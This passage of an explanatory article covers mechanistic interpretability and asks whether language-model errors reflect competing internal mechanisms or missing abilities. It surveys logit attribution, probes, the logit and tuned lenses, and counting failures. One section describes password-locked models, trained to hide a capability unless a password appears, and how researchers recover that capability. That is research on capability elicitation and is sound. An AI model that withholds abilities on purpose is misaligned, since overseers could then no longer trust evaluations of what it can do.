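# Model failures as competition between internal mechanisms

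## How a language model arrives at its next word

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one short piece at a time. It can get something wrong in one context that it gets right in another. For example, a model that normally completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple" may write "Google" if the false sentence "iPhone was developed by Google" comes first. Ortu, Jin and colleagues found this in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), using thousands of prompts built this way. Their prompts opened with the word "Redefine", so it is debatable which answer the writer wanted, but "Google" is still a false answer for someone who wanted to know who made the phone.

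An error like this has two possible explanations. Perhaps nothing inside the model computes the right answer, "Apple", for that input. Or perhaps part of the model does compute "Apple", but another part, which copies from the earlier sentence, gives "Google" a higher score. The two cases look identical from the outside but call for different repairs. A model that lacks an ability needs more training, while one whose ability is overridden by another mechanism may only need that mechanism weakened. Telling the cases apart requires looking at how the model produces its answer, which is what the field of mechanistic interpretability studies.

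### From text to a running sum

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily because of its modest size, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It looks up each input token in a learned table to get a starting vector, a list of 768 numbers called the token's embedding.

From then on, the model keeps one vector for each token position and repeatedly adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. It carries the original embedding plus everything earlier stages have added, and later stages take their input from it.

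Those stages come in layers, of which GPT-2 small has 12. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through an attention block and then through a block called an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network):

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. A head moves information from one position to another. For each token, it computes weights for that token and every earlier one, which add up to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the current position. Different learned parameters determine where a head takes information from and what it carries over, so researchers can study the two separately. In the iPhone example, the model predicts the next token from the final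 "by". Any information that affects the choice between "Apple" and "Google" has to reach that position, and only attention heads can move it there from earlier positions.

MLP blocks process each position separately. A block typically has four neurons for every number in the residual stream, or 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed non-linear function to get its activation. The neuron then adds its own output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a memory lookup, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the neuron supplies its output vector when the pattern appears.

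Heads, neurons and whole blocks are all called components, and each finishes by adding a vector to the stream. A mechanism, or pathway, is a set of components that together carry out one describable computation, such as recalling a company's name or copying a word from earlier in the text.

### From the running sum to a word

After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix to turn the final vector at the last position into a score for each of 50,000 tokens. The matrix holds one learned vector per token. Multiplying the final vector by the vector for "Apple", number by number, and adding up the products gives the raw score for "Apple", called its logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between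 logits. Adding ten to every logit would leave them unchanged, and a token whose logit is one point above another's gets about 2.7 times its probability. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding step is linear, the logit splits up neatly. Multiplying a total by the "Apple" vector gives the same result as multiplying each part by it and adding the results:

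logit of "Apple" = amount from the embedding + amounts from all the heads + amounts from all the MLP blocks

For GPT-2 small, there are 157 terms: one for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLP blocks. For more detail, a researcher can split the MLP blocks into their roughly 37,000 neurons. Each term is positive if its component raised the score of "Apple" and negative if it lowered it. The researcher can make the same list for "Google" and compare the two.

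The split is close to exact, but the model complicates it by normalising the final vector just before the unembedding step. In GPT-2, this means subtracting the average of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Newer models often use a simpler version that leaves out the subtraction. Researchers can absorb the linear parts into the unembedding matrix, but not the division, because the divisor depends on every component. Once a run has finished, the divisor is the same fixed number for every term, so the split holds. But if someone removes one head and runs the model again, the divisor changes, which slightly rescales every other component's contribution. Many studies leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

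A bigger limitation is that the list of terms includes only what each component adds directly. Suppose an early head copies information about "iPhone" to the last position, and an MLP block several layers later uses that information to raise "Apple". The direct contribution is listed under the MLP block, and the head may appear to have done nothing. The list can also overstate a component's effect, because some later components erase what earlier ones wrote to the stream by adding its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this in a small four-layer model, where an early component can appear to give a token a large boost that a later component cancels before the model makes its prediction.

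Most leading models still follow the outline of this standard design, but some recent ones depart from it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large open model that replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones and mixes them at every layer, using weights that depend partly on the input. Its MLP blocks also consist of many "experts", only some of which run for any given token. The model still adds each layer's output to a running state, but that output then passes through a series of mixing steps. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. Much of the detailed evidence about competing mechanisms comes from older and smaller models, where the final state is well described as a simple sum of layer outputs.

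### Induction heads and features

Copying is a recurring mechanism. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. At each position, a head in the earlier layer records which token came just before. The induction head then finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together, so it needs no stored facts. In the iPhone prompt, where "Google" has already followed "developed by", the same rule favours "Google". The paper also suggests that induction heads account for most of a large model's ability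 to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The evidence it gives for this is mainly correlational and much weaker than the evidence for simple copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) instead credits a largely separate group of heads.

A feature is a direction in the model's internal state that represents a recognisable concept, such as positive sentiment. The further the state extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In older word vectors, for example, subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris". Features rarely line up with individual neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is that models pack in more features than they have dimensions. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder,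 to rebuild the model's state from a few directions in a large dictionary. The reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the state remains unexplained.

### Three ways of intervening

Reading off contributions shows what happened in a run. To find out what would have happened otherwise, researchers change something inside the model while it computes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The rest of the model then runs on the altered stream, and the researcher records how the prediction changes.

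Activation patching copies an internal value from a model's run on one input into the same place in its run on another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues' primer, swapping in one MLP block's output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

Steering adds a chosen direction, usually a feature, to the residual stream. For example, subtracting enough of a sentiment direction makes a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

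### Votes and rivals

People compare these sums to votes because each component raises or lowers the scores of candidate words, and the word with the highest total is usually chosen. Research on factual recall makes the comparison more appealing. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines how models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads draw on the word "Colosseum" and raise the scores of associated words, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of which building the sentence mentions. "Italy" gets the highest total because both groups raise its score, even though most of the contributing mechanisms could not have produced it alone.

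The same study found that some attention heads raised the scores of answers that didn't fit the question. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's home country, one head still raised the score of "basketball". Other contributions are usually large enough to outweigh a stray one like this. If they were smaller, or the stray one larger, the model would make a mistake even though it still contained the parts that normally produce the right answer. This is roughly what people mean when they describe an error as one mechanism beating another.

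A ballot counts the same whatever the other voters do, however, while a head's contribution to the sum may depend on other heads. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that adds half a point to the gap between two answers would still do so if an earlier head changed. Patching one head at a time generally cannot settle this, so they changed two heads together in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small that works out which of two people's names should come next in a sentence. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only about 2.6 percent of its typical size. This gives some support to the voting comparison for this pair of heads, but Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, and it doesn't show that other circuits behave the same way.

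A more basic problem is that finding contributions on both sides does not show that the model contains two mechanisms, each capable of deciding the answer. Among 157 contributions, some will almost always favour "Apple" over "Google" and some the reverse, even if the model was trained on nothing about the iPhone and its answer is a guess. The "Apple" side might be a real computation that recalls who made the phone, or it might be a set of small, unrelated effects that happen to favour the same answer. The explanation of errors by competition depends on whether the two sides are real mechanisms in the model or only a convenient way of grouping the terms of a sum.

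## Losing a contest and lacking the ability

Two sides of a sum count as rival mechanisms only if they pass tests that an arbitrary grouping of terms would fail. Competition, defined this way, requires four things:

- Researchers can identify each mechanism separately, by what it computes, rather than by sorting components according to the answer they favour.
- Each mechanism settles the answer when the other is silent.
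- Both mechanisms are active on the input that the model gets wrong.
- Changing their relative strength changes the answer.

In the iPhone example, a researcher would have to find a pathway that recalls "Apple" and another that copies "Google" from the prompt. The researcher would then silence each in turn, check that both run on the misleading prompt, and see whether weakening the copying makes the model answer "Apple" again.

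A little algebra makes the conditions more exact. Let *r* be the amount by which the recall pathway raises the logit of "Apple" relative to "Google", *w* the amount by which the copying pathway does the reverse, and *b* the net effect of everything else in the model. The logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one is then

D = r − w + b

and "Apple" beats "Google" whenever D is above zero. Suppose that r is 3, w is 4 and b is 0. D is −1, so the model favours "Google". Silencing the copying pathway moves D to 3, silencing the recall pathway moves it to −4, and weakening the copying by anything more than a quarter is enough to flip the answer. If the model has no recall pathway, r is 0, and even removing the copying altogether produces only a tie. Since r and w may depend on each other, researchers still have to rerun the model after each change.

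The idea predates language models. In the Stroop task, people see colour words printed in coloured ink. They can easily read GREEN in red ink, but they name the ink more slowly than they would for a row of Xs. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, reproduced this effect with a small neural network in which one pathway processes the word, another processes the ink colour, and both feed the same response units. Training strengthens a pathway, and people have practised reading words more than naming colours, so the word pathway is stronger. An additional input representing the instructions makes the relevant pathway more responsive, so the weaker colour pathway can still determine the answer.

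Cohen and colleagues modelled a delay in people's responses rather than a wrong answer, but the structure is the same. The important difference is that they built the two pathways themselves, whereas researchers studying a language model have to find them. Until they find the pathways, several other kinds of failure look much like a lost contest.

### Failures that resemble a lost contest

The simplest alternative is that the model lacks the capability, meaning that no mechanism in it computes the right answer for that input. This can happen even when a fact is stored in the model's weights, because the question may not trigger its recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that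 leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model usually got each of four questions right without that passage. Two of the four reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they didn't write out any reasoning first. Part of that gap arises because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but counts as known only if it succeeds on all four of the tasks that test knowledge. But even on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 83 percent of the facts it had encoded.

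Calderon and colleagues attribute these failures to questions that differ from the contexts in which the model learned the fact. Their explanation doesn't require a rival mechanism. If a question doesn't trigger recall, r is close to zero for that question, and a rival would have almost nothing to outweigh, even though the fact is in the weights.

Whether a model lost a contest or lacked the ability also depends on which response counts as right. A model that cannot name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may still have a working mechanism for declining to answer, and that mechanism can lose a contest.

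A model can also compute a correct intermediate result too late to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. For each of six models, the paper collects cases in which the model completed both facts correctly on their own but failed the combined prompt.

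To find out when a model had worked out the intermediate answer (here, Lennon), researchers copied its internal state at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe what that state represents. Even in the failing cases, this recovered the intermediate answer 41 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Their explanation is that the model looks up the first fact in its early layers, and by the time it has finished, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 9 on average in successful runs and at layer 12 in failing ones. In two of the six models, however, it appeared slightly earlier in the failing runs.

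Biran and colleagues then tried a repair they call back-patching. They copied the internal state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and continued the run, so that the model could pass through some of its layers twice. Depending on the model and the position, this produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of the failures. They counted a success if any of the many possible pairs of layers worked, so these figures measure how often a repair exists, and a fixed choice of layers would do worse.

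The repair doesn't weaken any competing pathway, and a pathway that runs out of layers will fail whether or not it has a competitor. But competition may still play a part in some of these failures, because in 33 to 65 percent of them the researchers could recover the correct final answer from the last position, even though the model then produced a different one.

A third possibility is that the model carries out the wrong task correctly. If it processes "Redefine" in the iPhone prompts as an instruction to accept the new statement, then "Google" is the correct output for that task, and there need not have been a competition that "Apple" lost. Rewording the instruction to allow only one reading would help to distinguish the explanations. The error should then disappear if the model had misread the instruction, but persist if the model was copying from the false sentence, as long as that sentence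 stays in the prompt.

A failure can look a lot like competition when the model has only one graded computation with a badly placed threshold. Suppose a model uses one feature to judge whether a film review is favourable, and answers "yes" when the feature is above a certain level. A lukewarm but favourable review scores just below that level, so the model answers "no". A list of logit contributions would show some components raising "yes" and others raising "no", and a small push along the feature would correct the answer. To distinguish this case from competition, one can try to silence the "no" side while leaving the "yes" side intact, which is impossible if the same components produce both.

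### Asking again in different words

The easiest way to test whether a model has an ability is to rephrase the question it got wrong. If it then answers correctly, it presumably had the ability all along. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) based a study on this idea, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from two standard datasets, along with three solved examples, and collected six answers to each question. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as ignorant if all six were wrong, and left out the rest.

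They then repeated the known questions in settings designed to produce mistakes. The harshest setting put three false question-and-answer pairs before the question, while the mildest told the model to be factual and precise and gave one example. The models got 4 to 24 percent of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and setting, and 4 to 12 percent wrong even in the mildest setting. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had correctly given "pentahedron" as the term for a solid with five flat faces, but answered "pentagon" when told to be factual.

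Next, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known questions, but only 0.8 to 3.2 percent of the errors from ignorance. This large difference supports treating the two kinds of error separately, but some of it follows from how they sorted the questions. They chose the known questions because the model had answered them correctly under one wording, so almost any change of wording would probably have corrected a few errors. They chose the others because the model had answered them wrong six times out of six.

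The experiment also doesn't identify what went wrong on the known questions. A mechanism that continues the pattern is a plausible rival when the prompt contains false answers, but there is no obvious candidate when the prompt only asks for accuracy. Simhi and colleagues found that a simple classifier using the models' internal states could partly distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. It was right 60 to 70 percent of the time in the harshest setting and about half the time in the others, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The differences it detected in the internal states could come from a contest between mechanisms, a misreading or a failure of recall.

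Rewording a prompt can also mislead if the new wording supplies the answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore count a model as having a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

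Many prompts fall somewhere between drawing out an ability the model already has and supplying what it lacks. A worked example may show the model what format to use, or it may teach the method. The passages that Calderon and colleagues used to test for encoding, typically about 100 words long, never contain the answer, but they may narrow down the possibilities. Failure is even harder to interpret than success, because an untried prompt might have worked.

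### Finding the right answer inside the model

Instead of changing the question, researchers can look for the answer in the model's internal state. The most careful version of this test comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They begin with a definition of knowledge that can apply to a model's outputs and its internal states alike. For a given question, they take every possible pair of one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and calculate

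K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

A model that always scores right answers above wrong ones has a K of 1. The scores can be external, such as the probability that the model would produce each answer, or the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For internal scores, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. They trained it on separate questions so that it couldn't simply learn the facts in the test. If the internal scores give a higher K than any of the external ones, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

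The study tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and never produced "Volvo Buses", yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts.

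The probe reads the model's state after the model has processed the question *and* a candidate answer. This shows that the state distinguishes the right answer once somebody supplies it, but not that the model computes the right answer when it has only the question, which is when it gets the answer wrong. The result therefore doesn't establish that "BMW" outweighs "Volvo Buses" in a contest between the two.

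Other tests do show a difference between recognition and recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but generally not when they could pick it from a list. Gekhman and colleagues' results also suggest a difference. Always choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21 to 24 percent. Adding the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32 percent.

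Even if a probe finds the right answer in a state computed from the question alone, the model may not use that information. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite research in which a feature could be decoded even though it contributed little to what the network did. Only an intervention can show that the information affects the model's output.

### Weakening the rival

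Weakening the suspected rival mechanism is the test closest to the definition of competition. If this restores the right answer on inputs that weren't used to choose what to weaken, something was probably holding that answer back. But a general bias can do this too.

Suppose that the model has no mechanism for the right answer, so r is 0 in D = r − w + b. The rival's strength, w, is still 4. The right answer is a common word that the model slightly favours in every context, so b is 0.5. D is then −3.5, and the model gets the question wrong. Removing the rival raises D to 0.5, so the model now prefers the right answer, although it has no mechanism that computes that answer.

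The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. A change that pushes the model towards "yes" will fix many errors on questions whose answer is "yes", so it will look impressive if most of the test questions are of that kind. A good control is to make the same change on questions where the favoured answer is wrong. A bias will cause errors on these questions, while a mechanism that computes the answer should still give the right one.

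Questions with more than two possible answers also help. With only two, a model will get about half the questions right even if an intervention scrambles its preferences. Adding two whole numbers between 0 and 99 can give 199 different results, so luck and a general preference are poor explanations if weakening one mechanism makes a model repeatedly produce the right sum. Gekhman and colleagues ranked many candidates for a similar reason. If they had compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines" in the bus example, all of their scoring methods would have given much the same ranking and would not have revealed the hidden knowledge.

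Even when there are many possible answers, a test can mislead if the intervention supplies the correct one, as activation patching can. If a researcher patches a state from a successful "Apple" run into the failing one, the model may output "Apple" because the patched state already contained that answer, not because the failing run was computing it. Setting the suspected rival to zero avoids this particular problem.

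### Abilities hidden on purpose

When a model makes an ordinary error, nobody knows for certain whether it had the ability to answer correctly, so it is hard to tell how well any of these tests work. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to have an ability and then hiding it. Their password-locked models learn to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. In the coding experiments, a capable model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

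Further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program, so the training must have released an ability the model already had. Even training on the weak model's answers slightly improved performance on two of the four main tasks.

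Training with rewards for correct answers worked less reliably. The locked model imitated a weak model, which was so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Someone who tried only this method might have concluded that the locked model lacked the ability.

How a model acquires its lock also affects how hard the lock is to undo. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with small models on a toy task, locks present from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added after the initial training. Abilities that become hidden during ordinary training may be even harder to recover, because the researchers had deliberately made their models good at the hidden task.

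Password-locked models are therefore useful for checking tests of whether an ability exists, but less so for checking tests of competition. A locked model might simply detect whether the password is present and run either a strong routine or a weak one. The strong routine would then never run without the password, so it would be hidden without having lost a competition. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the internal computation could be a simple conditional like this, whereas naturally hidden abilities might depend on context in much more complicated ways.

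### Competence, performance and excuses

Linguists and psychologists have an older version of this distinction, between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965, and in 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should respect it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing or failing one test doesn't establish whether a capacity is present.

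Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily apply the first half of this to language models but tend to neglect the second. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, without reference to human knowledge. They also describe three kinds of factor that can stop a competent model from performing well.

A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the test also requires something irrelevant. Models often do better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when a prompt asks which sentence is better. A model can also fail because it does too little computation. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing before it answers, filled a gap in a sentence with "jars" after a few steps and with the correct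 "glow sticks" after more.

The remaining factor, which they call mechanistic interference, is the one that resembles competition. Their example comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Partway through training, a network can already contain a general method for solving these problems while memorised answers still spoil its performance on new problems. Performance improves once further training removes the memorised answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise suggests that "interference from competing circuits" might be a reason to discount some of a model's grammatical errors.

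The obvious objection is that this distinction can excuse any failure. Every wrong answer has some cause, and a defender of the model can always call that cause interference. By the same reasoning, one could say that a coin has the ability to forecast rain but that chance interferes. Appealing to "ideal conditions" makes the problem worse unless someone specifies those conditions beforehand.

The objection is right about claims that say only that a model has an ability but something interferes. Such a claim has content only if it names the interfering factor and predicts that the model will succeed once that factor is gone. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from a debate about analogies. Language models do well on puzzles that involve changing strings of letters, but worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason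 by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models are bad at. That reply could turn out to be wrong, because the models might still fail when given a reliable way to count.

Millière and Rathkopf also suggest asking where the failure comes from. A failure is weaker evidence that a system lacks competence if it comes from parts that don't normally contribute to success. A coin has no part that forecasts rain, so chance has no forecasting ability to interfere with. Finding the source of a language model's failure usually means examining its internal mechanisms.

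Anyone who claims that a failure comes from competition should predict specifically that weakening a particular mechanism will restore right answers on new questions, across many possible answers, and will do little for questions the model lacks the ability to answer. Sometimes a model doesn't improve at all. For example, steering left GPT-2 XL's accuracy on addition at zero.

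## Following two rival answers through the layers

To test whether one mechanism beats another, researchers need to measure how far ahead an answer is and which components put it there. They usually start with the logit difference. For a right answer A and a wrong answer B, this is

D = logit(A) − logit(B)

A is e^D times as likely as B. Each logit is a sum of amounts from the model's components, so D is a sum too:

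D = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …, where dᵢ = (amount component i adds to A) − (amount it adds to B)

Splitting a score up this way goes by the name of direct logit attribution. Take an invented model with only three components that matter:

| Component | Adds to A | Adds to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| MLP block | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.2 | −0.7 |

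D is −0.7, so B is about twice as likely as A. Without head 2, D would be +2.3 and A would be about ten times as likely as B, assuming the other components' outputs stayed the same.

The same measure works partway through the model. The logit lens takes the residual stream after some layer ℓ and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, as if no layers remained:

D_ℓ = norm(h_ℓ) · u_A − norm(h_ℓ) · u_B

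Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, and u_A and u_B are the unembedding vectors of the two answers. If the three components act in the order the table lists them and we ignore normalisation, D_ℓ goes from +2.0 to −1.0 to −0.7, so A leads until head 2 puts B ahead.

### What the difference hides

A component that lowers B by 1 gets the same score as one that raises A by 1. This happens in GPT-2 small on the iPhone prompts, where Ortu and colleagues found that two attention heads supplied almost 70 percent of everything that favoured the fact over the false statement. Both heads take their information from the word "Google" in the prompt and lower its score, and they contribute less to the score of "Apple" than the average head in their layers does. On a chart of differences, they would still look like heads that recall "Apple". They matter, because removing both cut the share of prompts on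 which the model gave the fact from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. But a head that only lowers the score of "Google" could not produce "Apple" by itself, so it doesn't count as a rival mechanism that recalls the fact.

Anything that raises both answers' scores equally cancels out in D. In the Colosseum example, some heads raise the scores of many countries. Comparing "Italy" with "France" would make those heads appear to have no effect, even though they help keep "Rome" from getting the highest score.

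D also leaves out every other token. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B how many animals of a certain kind a passage mentioned. The model was right 13.7 percent of the time when limited to the nine digits, but the right digit never came first when it could choose from the whole vocabulary. In a related test, Garcia doubled the length of the digits' unembedding vectors, which doesn't change how the digits rank against one another. Accuracy over the whole vocabulary rose from zero to about 26.5 percent, almost the same as when only digits were allowed in that test. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation had been outscoring the digits, which comparing one digit with another would not have revealed.

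For these reasons, researchers should report D, the individual logits of A and B, and the highest-scoring third answer. A single logit needs a reference point, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so a component that raises every token's logit equally scores zero.

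### Why early layers are hard to read

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but badly on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that on one passage it gives no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction is often the input token itself in more than half of the layers.

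The lens can misread intermediate states partly because it leaves out the remaining layers. If those layers nearly always add a certain vector, the model may depend on it, and decoding a state without it can give nonsense. Models also represent the same information differently at different depths, while the unembedding matrix fits only the last layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an early state may also hold information that only later layers use, such as the positions of words.

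These problems produce bias as well as noise. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of mismatch. The final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A may therefore lead in an early layer only because the lens favours A's token in every text.

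Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, first translates the state into the form that the last layer would use:

tuned logit of token t at layer ℓ = norm(M_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ) · u_t

Training fits a separate matrix M_ℓ and vector c_ℓ for each layer, with the model held fixed, so that the lens's output matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's output, whether right or wrong, training does little to teach the lens facts that the model doesn't use. The lens was far less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token much better.

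However, a lens trained to match the final output can learn to anticipate it. Suppose the model reverses its answer in layer 20 because of the word "not". A tuned lens at layer 10 could learn that sentences containing "not" end with the reversed answer, and show that answer ten layers before the model computes it.

### Late suppression in character counting

Language models are bad at counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'p's in apple is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

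The models' internal states nevertheless contained the count. In most layers, linear probes applied to the state at the word's last token were over 80 percent accurate at recovering the number of times a letter occurred in words they had not seen in training. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and stayed below 80 percent in Qwen 2.5 3B, the model for which the paper compares positions.

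Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each stage they calculated

gap = probability of the answer the model finally gave − probability of the right answer

The gap widened mainly in the last layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP block added 4 percentage points, then the last layer's attention heads added about 9 and its MLP block about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP block added about 7.5 points, and the other late components added almost nothing. The paper concludes that late components suppress a correct count.

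This gap is weak evidence of suppression. On prompts chosen because the model got them wrong, the gap has to end up positive, so it must widen at some layer. Models also often settle on a token late, whatever the task. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B reach their final choice only after about 85 percent of their layers. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a component that raises "1" lowers the probability of "2" even if it leaves the logit of "2" unchanged. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the leading token on factual prompts that the model completes correctly, so components that push answers down aren't specific to failures.

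Datta and colleagues get somewhat better evidence from activation patching. They took the output of one last-layer head in Qwen 2.5 3B from a prompt on which the model favoured the right count, and copied it into a run with a different word or letter. This moved the second run away from the first prompt's answer, by 10 to 15 percent of the distance between the two, whereas a helpful head should have moved it closer. So at least one late head works against the right count. They did not test whether removing the late components makes the models count correctly.

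Garcia explains counting errors without appealing to suppression. In Qwen3-8B, too, a probe can recover the count almost perfectly, but the direction it uses is nearly perpendicular to the digits' unembedding vectors, with cosines no larger than those of random directions. A count stored this way hardly affects the digits' logits, so no late component has to suppress it. In D = r − w + b, r is close to zero even though the count is in the state. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and report that a small correction to the unembedding matrix improved single-digit counting in six models.

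The logit lens supports Garcia's account for this task. On average, the right number ranked above the other numbers in 15.5 of 36 layers when the model answered correctly but in only 2.4 when it answered wrongly, so the wrong answers usually did not come from the right number losing an early lead.

Still, the output vectors can't be the only obstacle. Garcia's most successful repair for freely written answers retrained parts of the attention layers instead, and reached 83 percent accuracy. Any repair that trains on correct counts may also teach the model a new way to use the count, so its success doesn't show that the model already had a working mechanism.

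The disagreement is partly about what a probe can show. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) explains that if the logit lens finds the right answer, the information lies in a direction that the model later uses for its output, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The distinction matters because the paper uses the lens to argue that a model's last layers make its answers worse when the prompt contains false examples.

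### Wrong answers that lead in the middle

An answer can also lead in the middle layers and lose when the model is about to get the question right. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 278 pairs of contexts. The two contexts in a pair differ only in something like a "not", which reverses the right answer. For the same two candidate answers, Deng calculates the logit difference in each context and subtracts one from the other:

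difference at layer ℓ = D_ℓ in the first context − D_ℓ in the second

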